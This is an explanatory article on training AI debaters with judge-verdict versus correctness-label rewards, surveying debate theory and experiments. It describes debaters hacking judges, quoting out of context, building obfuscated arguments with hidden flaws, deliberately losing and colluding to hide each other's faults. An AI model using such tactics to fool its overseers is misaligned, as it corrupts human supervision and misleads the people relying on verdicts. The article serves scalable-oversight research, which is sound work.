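# Training AI debaters on judge verdicts versus training on correctness labels

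## Two ways to reward an AI debater

In debate training, two AI models, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less or is less capable than the debaters. A training algorithm then adjusts the debaters to produce more arguments like those that earned a high reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

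Verdict reward depends only on the judge's decision, so a debater gains by convincing the judge. It can be used without knowing the correct answer. Label reward depends wholly or partly on a correctness label, which is a record of the true answer that exists independently of the judge. The two rewards favour different behaviour, and in one common debate format a model cannot learn to argue from a label on the answer.

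### One round of training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built a small but complete version of the loop. A question with two possible answers goes to two copies of one language model, and then:

1. Each copy receives a prompt naming the answer it must defend, and writes an opening speech without seeing its opponent's.
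2. Each copy reads both openings and writes a second speech.
3. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts, reads the transcript of four speeches, picks a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.
4. A formula turns that confidence into a reward for each speech.
5. The training algorithm changes the debater's weights, the numerical parameters that fix how it responds, so that speeches with a higher reward become more probable.

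The judge's weights stay fixed. The debaters are copies of one model, so this is self-play, in which a model trains or is tested against itself. The judge gives no verdict until the debate ends, so Arnesen and colleagues had to estimate the value of an early speech. At each of the model's turns, they sampled two alternative speeches, continued the debate from each to the end, and averaged the judge's confidence over the endings.

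Best-of-N sampling can stand in for steps 4 and 5 and takes less compute. The model writes N speeches, a scorer rates them, and only the top one goes into the debate. The model's weights never change. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to make debaters more persuasive, with N up to 16. The method can only select speeches that the model already had a real chance of writing. For this reason, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, treat good results under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient.

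### Why anyone would do without labels

When correctness labels exist, a simpler method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses no judge or opponent. The model answers, an automatic checker compares the answer with a reference or runs the code, and the reward is typically 1 or 0. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLVR suits mathematics and programming, but its rewards usually measure only a narrow notion of quality.

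The case for verdict reward begins with tasks that have no correctness labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that if labels existed, one would train on them directly instead of using a model as judge. Their examples of tasks without labels include summaries of very long documents, open-ended research, and decisions that trade one value against another. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add creative writing and the design of experiments. People can label some of this work by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and by the time the labels arrive the model has changed, so they describe the outputs of an older version. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, point out that true labels are often prohibitively expensive even for RLVR. Khan and colleagues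 raise a worse problem that money does not solve, which is that once models surpass the experts, nobody can write the labels.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formalises a version in which the human judges debates instead of supplying labels. A true answer exists, but the learner never sees it.

Nearly every experiment on debate uses questions with known answers, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether debate had worked. An experiment can use these labels to measure results and still reward debaters based on verdicts. For example, Kenton and colleagues (2026) graded their model's answers throughout training, but the training algorithm didn't use the grades except in a separate RLVR run that served as an approximate upper limit.

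### QuALITY, a reading test with a hidden story

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers paid writers to read each text in full and write questions about it, then had other people answer without a time limit. The correct label is the majority vote of those readers and the writer. The researchers discarded any question that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Even for a reading test, producing labeled questions this way cost $9.10 each.

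A second group had 45 seconds per question, mostly to skim the text. The questions that most of this group got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the total. New readers with unlimited time, voting in groups of three, matched the label on 93.5% of a sample overall and 89.1% of its HARD questions. So the "truth" in these experiments is a careful but imperfect human consensus. Khan and colleagues applied a stricter standard by keeping only HARD questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

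Researchers turn a QuALITY question into a debate by keeping the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Only the debaters get the full story, which they may quote to the judge. Khan and colleagues use software to check each quotation against the story and mark it as verified or unverified, and they tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. A debater can still quote selectively or misread a passage, but it cannot pass off an invented quotation as verified.

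The judge here lacks information that the debaters have, which may be a poor model of a judge that lacks ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that superhuman systems would probably also exceed people in reasoning and knowledge, and that no quotation tool closes that gap. They therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge and debaters see the same material.

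### Who picks the answer

Debate formats differ mainly in who decides what a debater will argue for.

With assigned sides, the researchers tell each debater in its prompt which answer to defend. On a two-answer question with one correct option, one debater always has to defend the wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used this format.

In the proposer-and-critic format, one model gives an answer, a second model argues against it, and the judge rules only on the proposer's answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they still rewarded it only to the extent that the judge ruled against the proposer. The original 2018 proposal instead has both debaters state their own answers, which may be the same.

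Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed and, in some versions, the judge may ask questions. Researchers often make the consultant defend the false answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues regard this as an unfairly weak baseline because it forces the consultant to argue for something it would not have said. In open consultancy, the model picks its own answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested this version, along with an open debate in which one side defends the answer it would have given anyway.

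### The two rewards as formulas

Write $x$ for the question, $\tau$ for the transcript, $a$ for the answer that a debater defends and $y^*$ for the correctness label. Let $J(a \mid x, \tau)$ be the probability that the judge assigns to $a$ after reading the transcript. Then

$$R_{\text{verdict}}(a, \tau) = J(a \mid x, \tau)$$

$$R_{\text{label}}(a) = 1 \text{ if } a = y^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

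The transcript appears in the first formula and not in the second.

One of the QuALITY questions asks what a character named Russell fears most. The answer labelled correct is "being lost and alone", and one of the wrong options is "losing his mind". Suppose two debaters defend these answers before a judge who has not read the story, and the judge ends up giving "losing his mind" a probability of 0.7. Under verdict reward, the debater defending the wrong answer gets 0.7 and the one defending the correct answer gets 0.3. Under label reward, they get 0 and 1 respectively, regardless of the judge's probability or what either debater said.

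Verdict reward comes in several forms. Kenton and colleagues (2026) asked their judge for eight separate votes and rewarded each debater with its share, so a proposer with six votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, which is the logarithm of the odds. For the Russell question, this gives the false side +0.85 and the true side −0.85. In every version, the two debaters' rewards add up to a constant, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

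The example also shows a flaw in verdict reward, which gave 0.7 for a falsehood. A debater can raise its reward by being right and showing it or by learning what fools this particular judge, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Judge hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

### Why a label on the answer cannot teach a debater with an assigned side

Rewarding debaters according to the correctness label does not fix this problem when their sides are assigned, because of how training uses rewards.

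Training algorithms learn from differences between outputs that the model could have given to the same prompt. Arnesen and colleagues' method does this explicitly, by comparing two speeches for the same side of the same debate. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards of the two speeches, the algorithm trains the model towards preferring the first with probability

$$P = \sigma(\gamma r_0 - \gamma r_1),$$

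where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant that they set to 7 for debate. Take two speeches in defence of "losing his mind", one leaving the judge at 0.7 and the other at 0.5. Verdict reward gives $\sigma(7 \times 0.2)$, about 0.80, and the model shifts towards the first speech. Label reward gives both speeches 0, so $P = \sigma(0) = 0.5$. Had they defended the true answer, both would have received 1, and $P$ would again be 0.5. A model that starts with no preference between the speeches acquires none.

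Other algorithms have the same problem. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the expected update for a prompt is the average of $R \, \nabla \log \pi(s)$ over the speeches $s$ that the model might write, where $R$ is the reward, $\pi(s)$ is the probability of the speech, and $\nabla \log \pi(s)$ is the direction in the weights that raises that probability. The label fixes the reward when the researchers assign the side, before the debater writes anything, so $R$ is the same for every speech and comes outside the average. What remains is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1. Individual batches will still change the weights at random, but there is no tendency towards better or more honest arguments.

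### Where a label can act

A model can learn from a correctness label only if its reward varies with what it does. The simplest way to arrange this is to let the model choose the answer. A proposer that could have written either "losing his mind" or "being lost and alone" gets a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so training moves it towards the second. This is RLVR, and adding a critic and a judge would not change the reward. A critic can learn in the same way if its task is to classify a solution as correct or incorrect, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained one on that task.

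Alternatively, training can use the label to reward a correct verdict. The reward is then $J(y^* \mid x, \tau)$, the probability that the judge gives to the true answer, and it does depend on the speeches. In another of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues (2026) rewarded a lone critic for bringing the judge to the right conclusion about solutions from a proposer whose weights were held fixed. With two debaters on assigned sides, the designer must choose who receives this reward. If both do, the Russell debate comes out as follows.

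| Reward | Defender of the true answer | Defender of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence in the debater's own answer | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Label on the debater's own answer | 1 | 0 |
| Judge's confidence in the true answer, paid to both | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the truthful debater's reward is the same as under verdict reward, but its opponent's incentive is reversed. The opponent now gets 0.3, and would get 0.9 if it lowered the judge's confidence in the opponent's answer to 0.1. It could do this by deliberately losing the debate, whether by arguing weakly, quoting lines that help the other side, or admitting that its answer is wrong. Judge accuracy in training would rise, even though the judge had learned nothing and no serious attack had tested the true side's arguments. This reward also relies on the debaters knowing which side is false. If both are mistaken about this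 on a new question, the debater defending the true answer would give way, and the judge would hear no objection to the false one.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran QuALITY debates under two scoring rules. One rewarded individual wins, and the other treated the two opposing debaters as a team and rewarded them when the judge picked the correct answer. Cooperation can help. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. However, their cooperating debaters see only the judge's verdicts and must infer the truth from them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a harmful kind of cooperation, in which both debaters benefit whenever both answers look good, so each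 has a reason to keep quiet about the other's faults. Strict opposition removes this incentive.

Another option is to use the correctness label to give models different roles, as in prover-verifier games. One model is rewarded for convincing the judge of solutions labelled correct, and another for convincing the judge of solutions labelled wrong, so both still have a reason to argue well.

### Measuring persuasion, judging and answering

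A debater's persuasiveness needs no labels to measure. Its win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results. From many such pairings they computed Elo ratings, the skill scores familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share

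$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

of their debates. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the correctness label. When debaters are assigned sides, researchers usually measure it in self-play, so that neither answer has a stronger advocate. In the proposer-and-critic format, a judge can score well without evaluating the answers. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 75%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect answers. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is around zero when verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

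Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. Gould and colleagues consider this the final metric that matters after training, and "not necessarily the judge accuracy", because a developer may then want only the answers and can stop using the critic and the judge.

Lechner and colleagues use separate symbols for the proposer's answer ($\hat{y}$), the judge's verdict ($\tilde{y}$) and the truth ($y$). The proposer loses a debate when $\tilde{y} \neq \hat{y}$ and makes a mistake when $\hat{y} \neq y$. If both debaters know exactly how a reliable judge will rule and play perfectly, losses and mistakes both fall to zero. While the debaters are still learning, or when the judge errs, the two can differ widely. If a proposer answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but the critic is so forceful that the judge rejects every answer, judge accuracy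 is 20% and proposer accuracy is 80%. If instead the proposer is right half the time and the judge sorts its answers perfectly, judge accuracy is 100% and proposer accuracy is 50%.

Training on a bad judge's verdicts can still improve the proposer. Suppose the judge who rejects everything assigns correct answers a probability of 0.3 and wrong ones 0.1. Every verdict on a correct answer is mistaken, but correct answers still earn 0.2 more reward than wrong ones, so the proposer can keep improving. This improvement couldn't appear with assigned sides, because the debaters never choose an answer and only the judge's verdicts can be scored against the label.

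## What theory predicts when only the judge's verdict is rewarded

Verdict reward can produce honest debaters only if honesty convinces the judge better than lying does. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues base their whole method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying gives the opponent an easy way to win. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

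### Why one line of argument might be enough

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. But two opponents chose that path, each looking for the strongest point or reply available. If Alice has no answer to the expedited passport, that is evidence that the other replies she could have made wouldn't have helped her either.

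Irving and colleagues model the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one model proposes a solution for it to check, it can answer the questions in NP. If two perfect debaters alternate for polynomially many moves, it can answer the questions in PSPACE, which covers every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

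Counting the prime numbers below $2^n$ shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about $n$ splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test, so the judge can reward a true total that it could not have counted itself.

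They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise a digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, this fell to 74.4%. Both players chose their pixels by a search with full access to the judge, which made the test hard for the judge. But the liar couldn't fake a pixel, so the experiment tested lying less severely than a debate in sentences would.

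The original format doesn't force anyone to lie, but Irving and colleagues assigned the sides in this experiment to test the incentive directly. If an honest player beats every liar, a debater that is free to choose should learn to be honest. Later experiments with assigned sides are evidence about the 2018 argument for the same reason.

### What the argument assumes

Irving and colleagues expect debate to require a judge above some threshold of ability, beyond which only the debaters' own ability limits the method. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate may depend on concepts the judge has never encountered.

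A judge must also act on a refutation once it has heard one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 transcripts of debates that their strongest judge model got wrong. Half came from a logic task, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case. When only the verdict is rewarded, a debater earns no reward for finding a flaw if the judge still rules against it. More turns may help a poor judge. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened their judge, letting the proposer rebut the critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without a rebuttal.

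The 2018 proposal also had judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), whose judges did not have to follow this rule, explains the rule's purpose. If lies are easier to refute than the truth, the rule implies that an optimal debater never lies. A judge who overlooks an exposed lie because the rest of the speech was good weakens the incentive to be honest.

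The second assumption is that debaters play optimally, which no trained model does. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal are also close to honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument". Poor play can particularly hurt the debater arguing for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in their debates to that debater, which had usually picked poor quotations. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters become honest, they get no practice at exposing lies and lose the habit, so one of them can do well by lying again.

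Finally, the debaters need roughly equal skill, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play mostly ensures this by using the same weights on both sides. But it does not make the two jobs equally hard, which matters when one debater always proposes and the other always criticises.

### A toy model of skill and truth

A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, separates the advantage of being right from the skill of arguing. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks the true answer, and let

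$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = d + s_T - s_F.$$

Here $d$ is the advantage a debater gets from arguing for the true answer, such as better evidence or claims that survive checking. The terms $s_T$ and $s_F$ are the persuasive skills of the debaters arguing for the true and false answers. They include only skill that works equally well for any answer, such as fluency or a sense of what this judge likes.

In a debate between equally skilled debaters, $s_T$ and $s_F$ cancel, so with $d = 1$ the judge is right 73% of the time, however persuasive both debaters become. In consultancy, there is no opponent to cancel the consultant's skill $s$, so the log-odds move to $d + s$ when it defends the true answer and to $d - s$ when it defends the false one. If it defends each half the time, the judge becomes less accurate as the consultant improves.

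| Persuasive skill | Debate | Consultant defends truth | Consultant defends falsehood | Consultancy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 73% | 99% | 5% | 52% |

Khan and colleagues similarly write that a judge in consultancy who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

The gains cancel only if training helps both sides equally. Suppose debaters learn tricks that mainly help a liar, such as quoting out of context, and the false side gains 1.5 more than the true side. The log-odds drop to $-0.5$ and judge accuracy falls to 38%, worse than a coin toss. A critic that learns to raise groundless objections against correct answers would have the same effect. The developer could not detect this from the rewards, because in self-play with randomly assigned sides, each copy still wins half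 its debates and the total reward stays constant. Noticing that the judge has got worse requires correctness labels or some other check.

Researchers can measure the same quantity with Elo ratings. If one debater is rated separately for defending true answers and for defending false ones, the gap between the two ratings gives the judge's accuracy in self-play. A gap of 100 points means 64% accuracy, 200 points 76% and 300 points 85%. The value $d = 1$ corresponds to about 174 points. A debater could gain 500 points on both ratings without making the judge any more accurate, so verdict reward improves accuracy only if optimisation widens the gap. The selection experiments measure whether it does, and the 2018 argument implies that it will.

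### When true statements mislead

The toy model treats $d$ as a fixed positive number. Kovařík and Carey, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show how much $d$ can depend on the question. In their "feature debate", a world is a list of features, the debaters play perfectly and take turns revealing features truthfully, and the judge updates by Bayes' rule.

If the features are independent pieces of evidence about the answer, the log-odds add up much as in the toy model. The judge ends with its prior log-odds, plus the strongest evidence one side could present in the time, minus the strongest evidence the other could. The remaining error is the difference between the evidence that each side did not have time to present, so it is small when the best few arguments account for most of the evidence.

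Other questions go badly. A debate is sure to reach the truth if each debater can reveal as many features as the answer depends on. With even one turn fewer, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of hard question:

- One side may simply need more words. Suppose the question is whether ten statements are all true, each has an even chance beforehand, and all ten are in fact true. If the honest debater can confirm only three and its opponent talks about irrelevant things, the judge puts the chance that all ten hold at $(1/2)^7$, or under 1%.
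- The answer may hang on the last detail, as with whether the number of true statements is odd or even. Nine of the ten tell the judge nothing.
- A debater can also stall. It raises an unlikely-sounding problem that has an equally unlikely fix, and its honest opponent uses up a turn explaining the fix.

More training would not help with any of these, since the debaters already play as well as possible. Kovařík and Carey suggest that real debates may avoid some of the difficulty because debaters can make broad claims and be held to them, and a broad claim conveys more in one turn than a single feature does. They also propose swapping the speaking order as a check that needs no labels. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A small change is weaker evidence that it is, because in the example of the ten true statements the honest side loses whoever speaks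 last.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more damaging problem from experiments, many on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

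Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, though nobody knows which ones. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$, and therefore none at all. The honest debater can run a test proving that factors exist, but would have to find them to say which half of the claim is false. The dishonest debater can split the range again whichever half the debate moves into. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The dishonest arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

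In their recipe for such arguments, a debater takes the answer it has to defend and finds a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, says that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. The judge, checking one step at a time, finds nearly every step correct, as it would with an honest argument.

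This undercuts the PSPACE result, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. An unlimited debater would find the factor. Barnes and Christiano conclude that once the honest debater has limits, the judge can trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources. An expert may be justifiably sure of an answer through long experience and still be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

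*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge, which loses the advantage that made debate attractive: following only a short path through a large tree of arguments.

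Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path and give the second debater an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, states an answer, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
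3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains by the size of the inconsistency if she predicted its direction, and loses by as much if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats on it until the pieces are small enough for a human to judge directly. In that last round, the human's judgement takes the place of Bob's new figures.

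Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, which is consistent with his view that the conclusion is wrong. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, it is off by about 0.01. Alice could gain more only if she knew where the flaw was, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

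The paper proves that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward low. Honest provers get a more conditional promise, because Bob could also defeat a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about every part of it. The guarantee for them requires stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being changed to the wrong answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.)

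If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be mistaken to eliminate the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ now stands for the number of levels. Ignoring constant factors, three levels would require 64 debates for the drug question and 1,000 for the proof.

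This protocol therefore only partly answers Barnes and Christiano. An obfuscated falsehood should not win, but a true answer supported only by delicate arguments can lose, even when both debaters know it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) regard this as erring on the side of safety, and they suggest checking mathematical subclaims by machine and leaving less formal ones to debate. This does not resolve Barnes and Christiano's wider worry that many important decisions have no small or robust argument in their favour.

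### Judges who make the same mistake every time

Prover-estimator debate still treats the human's final judgement as correct. Random errors by the judge add noise to the reward that averages out over many debates, but a debater can learn to steer towards a mistake that the judge makes reliably. The 2018 digit experiment showed this on a small scale. The classifier's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely, while the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. A judge's accuracy on an ordinary sample of questions can therefore overstate its accuracy on the questions a trained debater will lead it to.

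Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) develop this objection in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. They show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose juries of varied judges as a possible remedy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Irving and colleagues had also suggested taking a majority vote.

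How much a jury helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and with seven judges this falls to 3%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority's error rate stays at 20%. On a question that each judge gets wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is wrong 65% of the time (worse than a single judge), and a debater trying to exploit judge errors will look for such questions.

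In practice, AI judges often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compares all ten three-member juries that can be formed from its five best judge models. The best jury was only slightly more accurate than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%), because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

Carro and colleagues tested more varied panels on claims about science and technology, after prompting the AI judges with true or false beliefs about each topic. Deliberation after the debate raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. Panels built from a single model fell from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be chance. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain for any of the AI panels. These results give some support to mixed juries, though the mixed panels varied in the judges' personas as well as their underlying models, and the researchers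 did not test simple voting with them. The debaters also argued for fixed statements and were not trained to find the panel's weak points, whereas Voudouris and colleagues worry about debaters that are.

In the single-model panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct one. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It is indirect evidence at best, since the judges were conforming to a majority and were not rewarded for exposing an error.

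### What training itself would have to achieve

Even a perfect protocol only describes what the best strategies are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how theory and experiments might combine into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) offer their protocol as a contribution to the theoretical part, and add that the full sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". Their own theorems leave much to training.

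The prover's answers are wrong at most a small fraction of the time if three conditions hold on nearly all questions. Training must reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover settles on a strategy, the estimator plays its best response, and the prover could not have done better given that response. The prover must also be able to answer the subclaims it puts forward, and its arguments must be stable. This result applies to the prover's accuracy averaged over questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in individual debates.

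The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because finding those answers would take exponential computing power. Actual training would have to find a good estimator from verdicts alone.

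Developers could tell from the prover's reward whether training has succeeded, without any correctness labels. If the prover can't support its answers with stable arguments that it understands, its average reward against a good estimator falls below a known threshold. This would be an advantage over ordinary self-play, where the win rate stays at 50% whether or not the correct answer tends to win. But if training leaves the estimator too weak, a dishonest prover could also score above the threshold.

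## Experiments that select persuasive arguments without retraining the model

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a judge should stay accurate, or become more accurate, as debaters get better at winning. The test that takes the least compute is to select persuasive speeches with best-of-N sampling and check the judge's verdicts against correctness labels.

### How much pressure selection applies

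Best-of-N sampling pushes a debater towards speeches that the judge likes. Gould and colleagues, of the research group Arcadia Alignment, calculate the size of this push by ranking a fixed pool of samples by the judge's score. Suppose the pool holds 50 samples, and the debater draws $n$ of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The sample with rank $r$, where 50 is the top, is the one kept with probability

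$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above $r$, and the second subtracts the chance that everything drawn ranks below it. With $n = 10$, the top sample's chance of being selected rises from 2% to 18%, while a middle-ranked sample's chance drops from 2% to 0.03%.

The effect of best-of-N selection is limited because it can make a given speech at most N times as likely as before. If a trick that fools the judge appeared in one out of 10,000 speeches, best-of-16 would raise that to at most 16 in 10,000. Training that doubled the trick's frequency ten times would put it in about a tenth of all speeches.

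Selection also starts over on every question, so a debater that wins one debate by sounding certain is no more likely to sound certain in the next. Training that changes the weights can make the habit appear in every debate. Gould and colleagues therefore warn that reinforcement learning may favour "universal judge-hacking" behaviours that their method can't detect.

Gould and colleagues still think selection is a reasonable proxy for training. In their experiments, selection often changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and in some cases accuracy fell while wins rose, a pattern consistent with judge hacking. They also cite earlier work on single models, in which best-of-N and reinforcement learning followed similar curves of accuracy against reward, with reinforcement learning going further along them. On that view, selection indicates the direction of training's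 effects but not their size. They concede that the correspondence is less clear with two players.

### Twenty debaters on a reading test

Khan and colleagues selected speeches for debates on QuALITY with a separate copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, could not see the story. This selector read each candidate speech beside a stock reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong", and the speech's score was the probability the selector gave to the speaker's answer. In one example, two speeches for the same answer scored 99.98% and 95.4%, and the higher-scoring one was used in the debate. Since the stock reply contains no argument, the score measures how convincing a speech is on its own and gives little indication of how well it would hold up against an opponent's arguments.

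With best-of-16 speeches and GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was as follows.

| What the judge had | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% |
| Consultancy | 54% |
| Debate | 76% |
| The full story | 92.5% |

Without help, the judge did no better than guessing. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. Human judges did better still, with 88% accuracy.

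How accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive matters more for verdict reward. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) by varying N and by adding critique-and-refinement, in which a model criticises a draft speech and the debater revises it. Each debater debated four others on 291 questions, arguing both sides, and received separate Elo ratings for defending true and false answers. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

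Debaters were more persuasive when defending the true answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating, as did judge accuracy in self-play. In the toy model, this means $d$ increased with skill, which is more than the 2018 argument requires. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates.

Much of this trend, however, comes from comparing better models with worse ones, because the underlying model predicted a debater's rating better than anything else did. A better model may simply understand the story better. Training optimizes a single model, so comparing versions of the same model is more relevant. When Khan and colleagues plotted the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo separately, win rate and accuracy still rose together. The gains in persuasiveness levelled off at N = 16. A version of GPT-4-Turbo with N = 32 did no better, although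 the researchers had also made its sampling more random, which may have hurt it.

### Where the true side's advantage came from

Verified quotations partly explain this result, since stronger debaters used more and longer ones. Judge accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotation tool and allowed only arguments, and it rose above that of the normal format when they allowed only quotations. The researchers point out that a liar who can't be checked can invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Selecting for persuasiveness may therefore have favoured truth because checked evidence was the most persuasive material available.

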